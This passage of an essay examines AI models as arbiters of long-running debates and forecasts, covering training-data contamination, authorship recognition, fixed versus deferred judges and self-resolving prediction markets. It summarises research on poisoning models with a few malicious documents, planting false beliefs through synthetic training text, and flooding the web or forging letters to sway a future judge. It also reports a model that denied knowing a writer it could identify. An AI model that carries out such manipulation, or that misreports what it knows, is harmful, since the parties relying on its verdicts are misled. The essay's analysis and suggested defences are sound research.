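Memory can also affect how convincing an argument seems. *MillStone* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Su and colleagues gave models factual claims with supporting evidence. It reports that the models were very receptive to new evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had already learned. A judge that had trained on many copies of Ben's argument might therefore find his letters more persuasive than Ana's. This evidence is indirect because the experiment used isolated claims rather than debates.

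Later commentary is more worrying because it can give the model a verdict to copy. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* openly focuses on the negative side of Yudkowsky's track record, which its author thought newer members of his community tended not to know about. A model asked to judge Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson may have absorbed the criticism without allowing for that focus. Forecasters also grade their own predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his were right, and other people often repeat the figure.

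Repetition like this adds almost no evidence. Suppose one careful essay has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of Ben having won, and nine other writers repeat its conclusion without checking it. The ten essays together still have a likelihood ratio of about 2. A judge that treated them as independent would multiply ten 2s and get 1,024.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly a model holds a false claim after training on many documents that treat it as true. When the claim was plausible, such as an invented decision by a professional golfer, the model used it in related tasks and usually stood by it when a second model pointed out contradictions. Telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense made little difference. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to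 correct.

"Ben won the argument" is a plausible claim, since nothing else the model has learned rules it out. The effect should be weaker for a real dispute, because Slocum and colleagues used a concentrated set of documents that all supported the same claim. Still, their result suggests that instructing the arbiter to ignore commentary may not fix the problem. Its verdict would tend to favour the person commentators declared the winner. Most of them wrote after the outcome was known, so they will sometimes have picked the person who was merely lucky.

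### When one side wrote more

A model tends to be more likely to give an answer that appears more often in its training data. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this by further training four small models on a mixture of true and false answers to the same questions. When a tenth of the examples were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least nine tenths were.

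When true and false examples were equally common, the models still leaned towards the truth, perhaps because they had learned it in their original training. A model may have no such earlier knowledge of who won an old argument. The share of unclear answers also changed little as the false examples increased, so an arbiter that has seen nine pages by Ben's supporters for every page by Ana's may rule for Ben without showing any doubt.

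The number of pages supporting a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents supported disputed medical claims in three open collections of training text. In one of them, Dolma, 61% of the relevant documents supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer, and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. People who hold an unusual belief have more reason to write about it than people who dismiss it. A similar imbalance could develop after a debate if the winner moves on to other subjects and the loser keeps arguing for ten years.

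Some evidence suggests that training filters out errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. But in the paper's own tests with random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer only 59% of the time, and smaller ones did no better than chance. The paper also warns that the filtering may fail when errors are consistent with one another. Someone who has defended a mistaken view for years has usually made it consistent, so this filter may not help much with debates.

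Repetition can also affect an arbiter that relies on web searches. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred facts attributed to a government or newspaper over those attributed to an individual or a social media user, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. If a search returns five copies of the same blog post, the arbiter should count them as one source.

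### Recognising the authors

Deleting the names from a debate often doesn't hide who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year.

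An arbiter would often have an easier task. It might have forty pages to work with, and longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The subject of a debate also limits the likely writers to a few people. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

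A paper's ideas can also reveal who wrote it. In another test, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on a new paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of 34 papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked for the author, it succeeded for 76%.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, had an older model pick a paper's author from five researchers in the same field, using only the title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Chance is a more useful baseline than the paper's figure for human researchers, which is oddly low at 11%.

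People who have published little are much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all. The arbiter's operators can therefore ask it beforehand how familiar it is with each party. This check works well on average but can fail. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude said it didn't know the writer, a self-described very minor internet personality, but reliably identified his writing.

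Obscurity protects less when an arbiter can search the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users and gave summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were easier to find than most. But an arbiter judging a public thread could often find it by searching for a sentence from it.

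An arbiter could also mistake an unknown debater for a more famous ally and judge the debater's letters by the ally's reputation. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. Given writing by a friend of hers who had published little, it wrongly guessed Piper and another member of their chat group. Piper also found that the reasons models gave for naming her were often nonsense.

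Recognition matters only if it changes the verdict, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings to papers by senior researchers and by people with many publications. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) later tested two models and found no effect of author identity. One model's scores averaged 7.43 without author identities, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones.

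In both cases, researchers supplied the author information openly. It isn't clear whether a model that recognises an author on its own would react the same way. If it does, it will probably favour the more eminent side, though recognition could count against someone widely mocked for past predictions. Using human judges doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that human reviewers frequently recognise senior, well-established authors despite anonymisation.

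### Texts written to sway future models

Once people expect an AI to judge their dispute, they have a reason to write for its training data. Some writing for models is harmless. Free Law Project's *SEO guide* describes a wiki that offers AI crawlers an index and plain-text copies of its pages, and a debater could publish an honest archive of letters in the same way. But the debater could also publish many articles under different names, all saying that the other side lost.

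Surprisingly little text may be enough to affect a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) describes joint research with Anthropic and others in which a small number of malicious documents gave models a hidden behaviour. Larger models needed about as many documents as smaller ones, despite training on far more ordinary text. However, the behaviour was simple and low-stakes, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

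Changing a model's opinion of a famous debate should be harder than planting the hidden behaviour. That behaviour had little ordinary text competing with it, whereas a famous debate has thousands of pages from both sides. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, models seldom adopted a false answer that made up only a tenth of the examples. A little-known dispute is probably more vulnerable. If one party wrote the only three pages about it on the web, the model has nothing else to learn from.

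The bias would favour whoever had the most time, money or interest in the result, which in disputes about AI might be a company. Forgery is another danger. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two imitations of each of 166 Reddit users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments. For 45% of these users, it later attributed at least one of the imitations to the real person. Someone could publish a fake letter in which Ben admits defeat, and a future model might accept it as his. The parties can guard against this by depositing dated copies of their letters with someone they both trust.

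### Earlier AI verdicts in the training data

AI verdicts on old debates already appear online. Karpathy published GPT-5.1's grades for Hacker News commenters, and a model trained on that page may treat the grades as facts about those people.

LongtermWiki, Gooen's record of AI safety debates and track records, is another likely source. Early on, language models wrote all of it, for about $3–6 per basic page. It was deliberately somewhat opinionated, representing roughly the middle view among people who give great weight to the long-term future. Claude supplied many of its percentages and letter grades, and some of the uncited ones were probably guesses. A later model could learn a forecaster's grade without learning that it was a guess. It could also absorb the wiki's general outlook and apply it when judging a dispute about AI risk.

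The amount of such text is growing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the web text from August 2026 that passed quality filters. Most of that text has nothing to do with old debates, but the estimate shows how easily one model's conclusions can reach the next model.

This would push later verdicts towards the first one, whether or not it was right. It would also make agreement between judges less informative. Suppose a 2030 judge is wrong in 20% of disputes, and a 2040 judge ruling independently would be wrong in 10%. When they agree on which of two sides won, they are both wrong about one time in 37. If the 2040 judge instead repeats the earlier verdict half the time, that rises to about one time in eight.

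Publishers can reduce the problem by labelling AI verdicts clearly and linking to the evidence, so that developers can exclude the verdicts from training. People who want several independent rulings should also collect them all before publishing any.

### Testing for contamination

The simplest test is to swap the names on Ana's and Ben's letters. If the judge originally ruled for Ben and now rules for Ana's letters, which carry Ben's name, it is probably relying on the name. If it still rules for Ben's letters, it may be judging their content, or it may have recognised his writing and ignored the name. This test therefore provides little evidence about a judge that can identify authors by style.

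As in other swap tests, the operators also need to repeat the unaltered case. Desai and colleagues did this when they tested whether dates influenced judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. For each of three leading models, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on either prose or ideas, no more than rerunning the unaltered prompt did.

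Paraphrasing both sides' letters can reveal a judge's preference for familiar wording or style. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a paraphrasing method aimed at personal style reduced a standard measure of author identification by 60–70%. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting private reviews with a model cut accuracy from about 41% to 15%. But for Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 16.8% to 10.4%, and stories and research papers were the least affected.

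A paraphrase keeps the ideas, so it doesn't remove any prejudice that depends on them. It can also change a forecast, for example by turning Ana's "very likely" into "probably", so the rewriter should leave probability words, numbers and disputed terms such as "common" untouched. Before the model judges the paraphrase, a separate session can try to name the authors, to test whether their identities are hidden.

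An invented debate with the same structure removes more of what the judge remembers. Ana and Ben could become two strangers in an imaginary country arguing about crewless ferries. The mattress in the road would become a drifting fishing net, and the ferries would reach the same share of trips by the deadline as driverless taxis did. Schuster and colleagues used invented people and places for the same reason, so that what a model learned in training couldn't determine which fact it preferred. If the judge rules for Ben in the real case and for Ana's counterpart in the invented one, commentary on the real case may have influenced the judge.

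The difference could also be legitimate, because the judge may have relevant information about road traffic that doesn't apply to ferries. The invented version may also be too easy to recognize, so that the model treats the ferries as driverless cars. Using several invented versions, written by different people, would make the result less dependent on one choice of story.

A fourth test swaps the positions, rewriting the letters so that Ana doubts driverless cars and Ben expects them, with each writer's style and the facts about 2025 unchanged. A judge that rules for Ben in both versions is favouring the person. One that rules for the doubter in both may be judging fairly, since the same facts support the doubter each time, but it may also have just absorbed the opinion that the doubters were right. To detect this, the operators can change the facts too, for instance by inventing a 2025 in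 which driverless cars carry half of all passengers. If the judge still rules for the doubter, it isn't using the evidence.

Reversing the positions of a famous debater may not work, because the model may detect that the person never held those views. The rewriter may also accidentally give one side weaker arguments. A model that passes all four tests could still be wrong about the debate, because the tests measure only whether irrelevant changes affect its verdict.

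### Whether wide reading is an advantage

One can reply that we want judges to be well read, as we want historians to be. A model trained on Ana's other writing may know that she always used "common" to mean "easy to find". It may also know that Ben's point about rare situations was standard among engineers in 2015, so he deserves less credit for originality, or that he said on another site that he expected driverless cars by 2020.

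This is a good argument for letting the arbiter use wider context, particularly to interpret vague words. A wrong guess about what "common" means could change the verdict more than mild contamination would. A time-limited model has less of this context, so keeping a judge ignorant also makes it harder for the judge to interpret vague words.

But the historian can cite the documents, and other historians can check them. When a model relies on memory, the parties may not learn what it remembered, whether the source was reliable or whether the words were really Ben's. The model may also have more information about one party than the other. If Ana wrote 200 blog posts and Ben wrote none, the model can use her posts to interpret her generously or to find a contradiction, but it has no posts by Ben to use in the same way.

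The arbiter can get most of the benefit without relying on memory. A separate session of the model can search for what each party said elsewhere and add the relevant passages to the file, with dates and sources, so that both parties can check them. If the model remembers Ben predicting driverless cars by 2020 but nobody can find the post, the arbiter shouldn't count it against him.

The judge will still have absorbed a general impression of who won a famous debate, and adding documents won't remove it. A verdict against that impression is therefore better evidence than one that agrees with it. Suppose nearly everyone has written that Ana lost, but the judge goes through the letters and the 2025 figures and finds that she won. The general impression would have pushed it toward Ben, so it probably found something in the evidence. If it rules for Ben, readers should check whether the reasons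 it cites would convince someone who had never heard of the dispute.

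## Naming the judge now or leaving the choice to the future

Ana and Ben can run swap tests on a judge only once they know which model it is. They could name an exact model and prompt when their argument begins (a fixed judge). Or they could leave the choice until they want the verdict, then either follow an agreed rule or let whoever asks for the verdict choose (a deferred judge). They can inspect a fixed judge from the start, but a deferred one will probably be more capable.

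### The case for a fixed judge

Andrew Hall argued for fixed judges in January 2026, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. He says a market's method of settling contracts should be hard to manipulate, usually accurate, open to inspection before anyone bets, and neutral between traders. Human committees and token votes have trouble resisting manipulation and staying neutral, because the people who rule may hold bets or take bribes. A language model has no financial stake in the outcome, and nobody can alter it after training. Hall also expects models to be accurate enough for many markets. He therefore wants whoever creates a contract to record the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain, so that traders can inspect them before deciding whether to bet.

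Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them because it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that prices in disputed markets mix the chance of the event with guesses about a distorted ruling. Suppose a fixed judge accepts every true claim but also 20% of false ones. A trader who gives a claim a 30% chance of being true should expect a Yes ruling with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and will pay up to 44 cents for a contract that pays a dollar on Yes. Anyone who knows the judge's error rate can work back to 30%, but everyone else will think the market gives the claim a 44% chance of being true.

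Fixed sources can cause mistakes too. One of Hall's examples is a market on when the US government shutdown would end, which was settled using a federal personnel office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An AI judge restricted to that website would have made the same ruling.

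Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, and he advises blockchain projects, which might gain business from his plan. But his main argument doesn't depend on a blockchain, because two friends could get much the same protection by emailing each other the name of the model and the prompt.

### The case for waiting

Ozzie Gooen had earlier proposed nearly the opposite. Forecasters would answer hard questions now, and most of the answers would be judged shortly after AGI arrives. He argues that specifying and carrying out evaluations is one of the main costs of forecasting, and that AI systems after AGI could probably do it more cheaply and much more accurately. He also thinks there is at least a 20% chance that legal contracts would stay in force for a significant time after AGI. If they did, contracts signed today could guarantee both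 the evaluation and the prizes, though they might lapse if AGI took longer than 30 years.

Gooen adds that the evaluation matters mainly because of what forecasters expect from it, so the best system is the one that motivates them to be accurate and useful at the lowest cost. This standard suits someone who wants good forecasts now, but Ana and Ben need the verdict itself to be good.

The premise about contracts is the most doubtful, but Ana and Ben don't need it if they aren't betting. They only need their letters to survive and someone to have a capable model read them.

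### Keeping one model for twenty years

Suppose Ana and Ben start a new argument in 2026, to be settled in 2046, and choose a specific model as the judge. They may lose access to it within two years. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. GPT-5.1, which Karpathy used to grade Hacker News threads, will follow in April 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice and can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for developers who want to keep using a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4 was available from May 2025 to June 2026. A blockchain record would prove which model they had chosen but wouldn't let them run it.

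In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise continued access, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such commitment for other models. Ana and Ben would be safer choosing an open model and each keeping a copy, along with a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any change.

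Even the same model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a crypto news site's reply to Hall, points out that the losing side could run the prompt again and get the opposite answer. The usual precaution is to set the model's temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in its choice of words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero. The steadiest judge's verdicts varied between runs on 0.13% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's varied on 5–10%. On close calls, the figure was about 40%.

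The remaining variation comes partly from the hardware, because chips do many calculations at once and can finish them in a different order each time. Bankless describes a system from EigenAI that gave identical output in 10,000 test runs. The system requires everyone to use the same type of chip, which could be hard to find in 2046. Exact repetition doesn't make a verdict correct, the distinction behind the title of *Reliability without Validity* (2026). In a close case, the system would repeat one of two almost equally likely answers.

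An easier solution is to agree beforehand on a number of runs and report how they split. If a judge favours Ana in 60% of runs, Ben has a 40% chance of winning a single run and still about a 17% chance of winning the majority of 21. Treating a 60–40 split as nearly a draw would give the loser less reason to demand another run.

The fixed judge's training data will also lack twenty years of events, products and changes in language. One AI forecasting bot assumed by default that Joe Biden was still running for president in 2024, and needed news articles to correct this. A judge from 2026 would need a briefing on most of what had happened by 2046, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. But the judge can't have trained on the outcome or on anything written about it, so it could judge what was foreseeable in 2026 while a later model established what happened.

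### Trusting a judge that doesn't exist yet

A judge built in 2045 would need a much shorter briefing, but Ana and Ben can't test it in 2026. Gooen himself worries that AI systems after AGI might have such different values and ways of thinking that their answers would seem useless to us. He suggests that a judge could be "too smart" to apply terms defined by less intelligent people. For instance, it might replace "common" with a better way to describe how widespread a technology is, and so answer a question that Ana and Ben didn't ask. Ana and Ben also can't assume that a more capable judge will be less biased.

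They can test the judge in 2046, before it receives their letters, but by then each will probably want the tests to favour a judge that sides with them.

They may also disagree about which model to use. "The best AI available" could mean the best at mathematics, at history or at following instructions, and the choice can affect the result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* looked at 15 pairs of competitors whose order the researchers thought they knew. Repeated runs of the main judge always gave the expected order for 12 of the pairs, but only eight pairs kept that order with every judge.

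If the person asking for a verdict can also choose the model, they can keep trying models until one agrees with them. Suppose each of five leading models has a 30% chance of ruling for Ana. If their rulings were independent, the chance of at least one ruling for her would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 30%.

One commenter on Gooen's proposal raised the problem of having to predict what someone smarter than you will conclude. This problem is less serious for factual questions. If Ana thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and trusts the judge to find the truth, she should also expect a 70% chance that it rules the claim true. She doesn't have to anticipate its reasoning. If the judge gets 5% of claims wrong, her figure becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. With a vague claim, however, she also has to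 guess how the judge will interpret it, and expertise in the subject won't help her much with that.

### Rules for choosing a later judge

A dated rule can prevent Ana and Ben from each looking for a model that favours their side. For example, they could agree to use the highest-ranked model from each of three makers on a named public leaderboard on 1 January 2046, and to accept the majority verdict. They would need a backup in case the leaderboard no longer existed. Using several models makes the exact ranking matter less, which helps because rankings are imprecise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that between a fifth and three-quarters of neighbouring positions on the leaderboards it studied were statistically indistinguishable.

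They could also write the prompt now and leave only the model to be chosen later. This would preserve their definitions, and the later judge could still use everything it had learned by 2046. OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires, so they could start with one of its models and follow the recommendations. If each model lasted 16 months, there would be 15 replacements in twenty years. OpenAI would choose each one, which would be a problem if the argument was about OpenAI.

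A new model may also follow the old prompt differently. OpenAI advises its customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the results. Ana and Ben could similarly invent a few dozen cases in 2026 and record the verdicts they both accept. A later model would qualify only if it agreed with nearly all of those verdicts. This would show whether the model used words like "common" as they did, though it wouldn't reveal everything about its values.

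### What a distant prize is worth

Gooen wanted prizes to motivate forecasters, but a prize that arrives after AGI may not be worth much to them today. Suppose it has a 20% chance of ever being paid, the payment is ten years away, and the forecaster discounts future money at 5% a year. As a share of its face value, the prize is now worth

0.2 × 1/1.05¹⁰ = 0.2 × 0.614 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. The prize would have to be about $814 to be worth as much as a certain $100 today. Most of the loss comes from the doubt about payment, since the delay alone would leave the prize worth 61%.

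One commenter under Gooen's post argued that this would keep professionals away, because a given chance of not being paid works roughly like a tax of the same size on the effort of making better predictions. The long wait also means that forecasters can't learn from their results, and nobody can find out in the meantime whose forecasts deserve more weight. The commenter gave such a system less than a 4% chance of adding more than $1 million of value compared with simply paying some smart people for their opinions. Gooen gave the idea a 2% chance of being considered useful in ten years.

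Another commenter doubted that money would matter after AGI, because it would be worthless if everyone were dead and of little use if everyone lived in luxury. The commenter added that people's views on how AGI will go would affect their estimates of whether they would win a bet about it and whether anyone would settle it, which makes the prices hard to interpret. Gooen replied that many people would still care about their share of the world's resources, even in a paradise.

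He also argued that the risk of extinction isn't like a tax. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in a week, and you can invest $50 now to receive $70 in two weeks. If you weren't going to spend the $50 this week, it would be no use to you if you died, so only the case where you survive matters, and in that case you gain $20. The investment is therefore worth making, even though the expected payment is only $35, which is $15 less than you put in.

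This is a good answer for savings but not for work, because a forecaster who spends a month of evenings studying a question loses those evenings whether or not the world ends. Gooen acknowledged that forecasters might mainly be giving up time, in which case the chance of payment still matters.

He and others suggested investing the money while people wait. In the example, a prize that grew at 5% a year would be worth 20% of its face value instead of 12%, because the delay would no longer reduce its value. Investing the money wouldn't reduce the 80% chance of never being paid.

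There is some evidence that long-range forecasts are poor. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that, a few days after opening, markets due to resolve in a year contained essentially no information beyond the base rate, the share of such questions that resolve Yes. But this might be because distant events are hard to predict, not because traders lack a motive to try.

Removing prizes wouldn't necessarily help. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that concern for reputation was enough to distort forecasts when people preferred earlier rewards to later ones. So Ana and Ben may not give their honest expectations about 2046 even if they bet nothing.

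### Chains of yearly markets

One participant in the discussion suggested a way to shorten the wait. Each year's market would pay according to the price in the next year's market, and only the last market would pay according to the real answer. Traders would then wait only a year for each market to pay out.

The objection is that the prices could agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose a claim trades at 10% and you are sure it should be 60%. If next year's price is also 10%, you get back only what you paid. You can profit from being right only by buying again every year until the end, so you still face the long wait that the chain was supposed to remove.

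The reply was that prices may correct gradually. If they rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, a trader makes money each year. Traders could also wait until the last year to buy. That would make the final price accurate, but by then hardly anyone needs a long-range forecast.

### Markets that never look up the answer

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people without anyone establishing the outcome. It works like this:

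1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. Once it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast.

If the previous forecast was p, Ana states s and the final forecast is f, her payment is proportional to

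f ln(s/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If a forecaster raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the final forecast is 80%, she scores about 0.17. If the final forecast is 40%, she loses about 0.17. If she repeats the previous forecast, she scores zero, so forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing.

The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because they have seen more information than Ana had. Ana might still try to mislead them, particularly by exaggerating, since the scoring rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement. But her exaggeration matters less as more independent information arrives after her forecast.

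Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on this effect, and the limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional forecaster. Suppose each later forecaster has one independent clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By their formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the final forecast Ana should expect within one percentage point of her honest belief, whatever she says. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula requires 149. With enough later forecasters, honesty is Ana's best strategy as long as she expects the others to be honest.

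The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, share the same starting beliefs and have independent information once the truth is taken into account. If they have all read the same articles, or are AI models trained on much the same text, the last assumption fails and the market could reward a mistake they all share. The proof also assumes that the question has a true answer. If people were forecasting whether driverless cars would be "common", the market would reward Ana for guessing which meaning later forecasters would adopt. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

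Others have suggested settling an ordinary market at its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical, because such a market is a bubble, with prices tied to nothing outside it. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. However, the traders had expected the replication results to decide their payments, so the case is little evidence of how they would have traded had they known the final prices would be used.

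Some traders may answer the question honestly anyway. *Self-resolving information markets* calls this the "face value" hypothesis and reports a laboratory experiment in which trading was highly similar in both kinds of market. In a later study with the same main title, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that matched markets of the two kinds resembled each other significantly more than random pairs did. That is a weak test, and traders with large sums at stake might learn to profit by coordinating on a false answer.

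*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities. Either the event or the submitted evidence can settle the market. This might suit a long-range debate, because a later arbiter could use the collected evidence even if nobody trusted the market's own ruling.

### Writing to please the judge

Predicting what a judge will say is sometimes the goal. In Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*, 113 people traded on how highly one man would rate various films, and he then watched five of them. Traders were right to study his taste. In a debate about driverless cars, studying the judge instead of the cars would be wasted effort or harmful.

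This temptation is strongest with a fixed judge, because the parties can consult it as often as they like. Ana could write 100 versions of a letter containing the same forecast, have the judge grade them all and send Ben the one with the highest grade. If the grades follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, though her forecast would be no better. Ben could do the same, and the advantage would go to whoever had more patience or computing power.

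Writing style matters much less when the parties state probabilities and the judge only has to look up a fact. If Ana writes "80%", her Brier score depends only on that number and whether the event happened. Elegant prose can help her when the judge has to interpret vague words or grade her reasoning, which are the main reasons for wanting an AI arbiter.

If the judge is a future system that she can't yet identify, she can't test her letters on it. If she also expects it to have better information than she does, her best strategy is mostly to be right. But she may still try to guess what it will favour. She could test her letters on today's models and hope that later ones score them similarly, or avoid criticising AI in case the judge marks her down for it.

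Ana and Ben can remove much of the temptation by choosing the judge after they have written their letters but before they learn the outcome. They could leave the finished letters with someone they both trust, then draw one of several suitable open models by lot. That way, neither could have tailored the letters to that particular model or picked it to suit the result.

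## Writing the judge's instructions and procedure

Even a judge that Ana and Ben draw by lot needs instructions, and whoever writes them can bias the verdict. The two can guard against this by agreeing on a procedure while they are still arguing, and by splitting the later work into steps that each of them can check. Nobody seems to have tried such a procedure from start to finish on an old debate. Experiments support some parts of it, and the remaining parts only seem sensible.

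### While the argument is still going on

The parties should store their complete letters, because anyone who picked excerpts would be deciding which evidence the judge sees. They should also save copies of the pages they cite, since links stop working. Finally, they should save any survey or market price that shows what other people expected at the time.

Each side should then write down what would count against it, which is much easier to do before anyone knows the outcome. In 2015, Ana could have said that she would be wrong if people in most big cities still couldn't hail a driverless car ten years later. Ben could have said that he would be wrong if such cars carried a tenth of all passengers.

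They could also have described a few possible versions of 2025 and estimated how probable each one was on Ana's view and on Ben's, much as Tetlock had his experts do. The arbiter then wouldn't have to make up the numbers for a likelihood ratio.

The last step is to agree on what the key words mean. Ana could write "80%" beside "very likely", and the two could define "common" as "residents of at least ten big cities can hail one at any hour". If they can't agree on a reading, they can record both and have the arbiter rule on each. They will usually need to define only two or three words. Defining every word would turn the letters into a contract, and they wanted an arbiter partly to avoid writing one.

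### What they wrote and what they meant

Over ten years, situations will still arise that the agreed wording doesn't cover, so the parties also need to decide whether the arbiter should follow their words or their intentions. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, the forecasting researcher David Manheim compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, while international accounting relies more on principles such as good faith and full disclosure. Rules are predictable, but people find loopholes that someone has to keep closing. Principles cover unforeseen cases, but they only work if people trust whoever applies them.

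Manheim thinks forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers of forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. For example, a question about how many people would catch Covid-19 in the first half of 2020 could end up measuring how quickly governments rolled out tests. He suggests that a question's intent should decide the result only when the wording is ambiguous.

One commenter objected that wording can be clear to one person and unclear to another, and doubted that a flexible approach works beyond a small group of like-minded people. Even in a group as small as Ana and Ben, the loser will be tempted to call the wording ambiguous. They could settle this by asking several models and a few outsiders, separately, what the sentence means, and treating it as clear only if nearly all agree.

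AI models are good at following a definite rule to the letter. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented case that another team had given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a woman was badly injured in a car her friend was driving. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap.

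In some versions, a rule required the judge to use the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which under precedent was the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time, close to chance.

Some of the judges' departures may not have been mistakes, because a standard leaves room for discretion. The rule and the standard also differed in which facts mattered, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of looser wording. The main limitation in applying the experiment to an arbiter is that even the standard came with precedents explaining how to apply it, while Ana's word "common" has none.

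In another experiment, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Law students had done much the same, but 31 federal judges given the same case had been swayed by sympathy. An AI arbiter may therefore be less likely than a person to favour Ana because she is likeable. It might still mark her down for angry letters. The experiment didn't test this, because it varied the defendant's history and conduct but not the tone of the arguments.

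It is hard to make a model weigh the letter of a text against other considerations. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that GPT-4o kept dismissing sympathy as irrelevant even when they told it to consider sympathy. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case, but the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

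These results suggest that telling a model to "balance the wording against the parties' intentions" may not produce much balancing, though what a writer meant differs from what is just, and newer models may be more flexible. It is safer to have the model judge the case twice, once by the wording and once by the parties' intentions, and to report both results. If Ben wins both times, nobody needs to choose between the two approaches. If the results differ, Manheim's rule can decide, and both sides can see that the outcome depends on it.

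### The order of work

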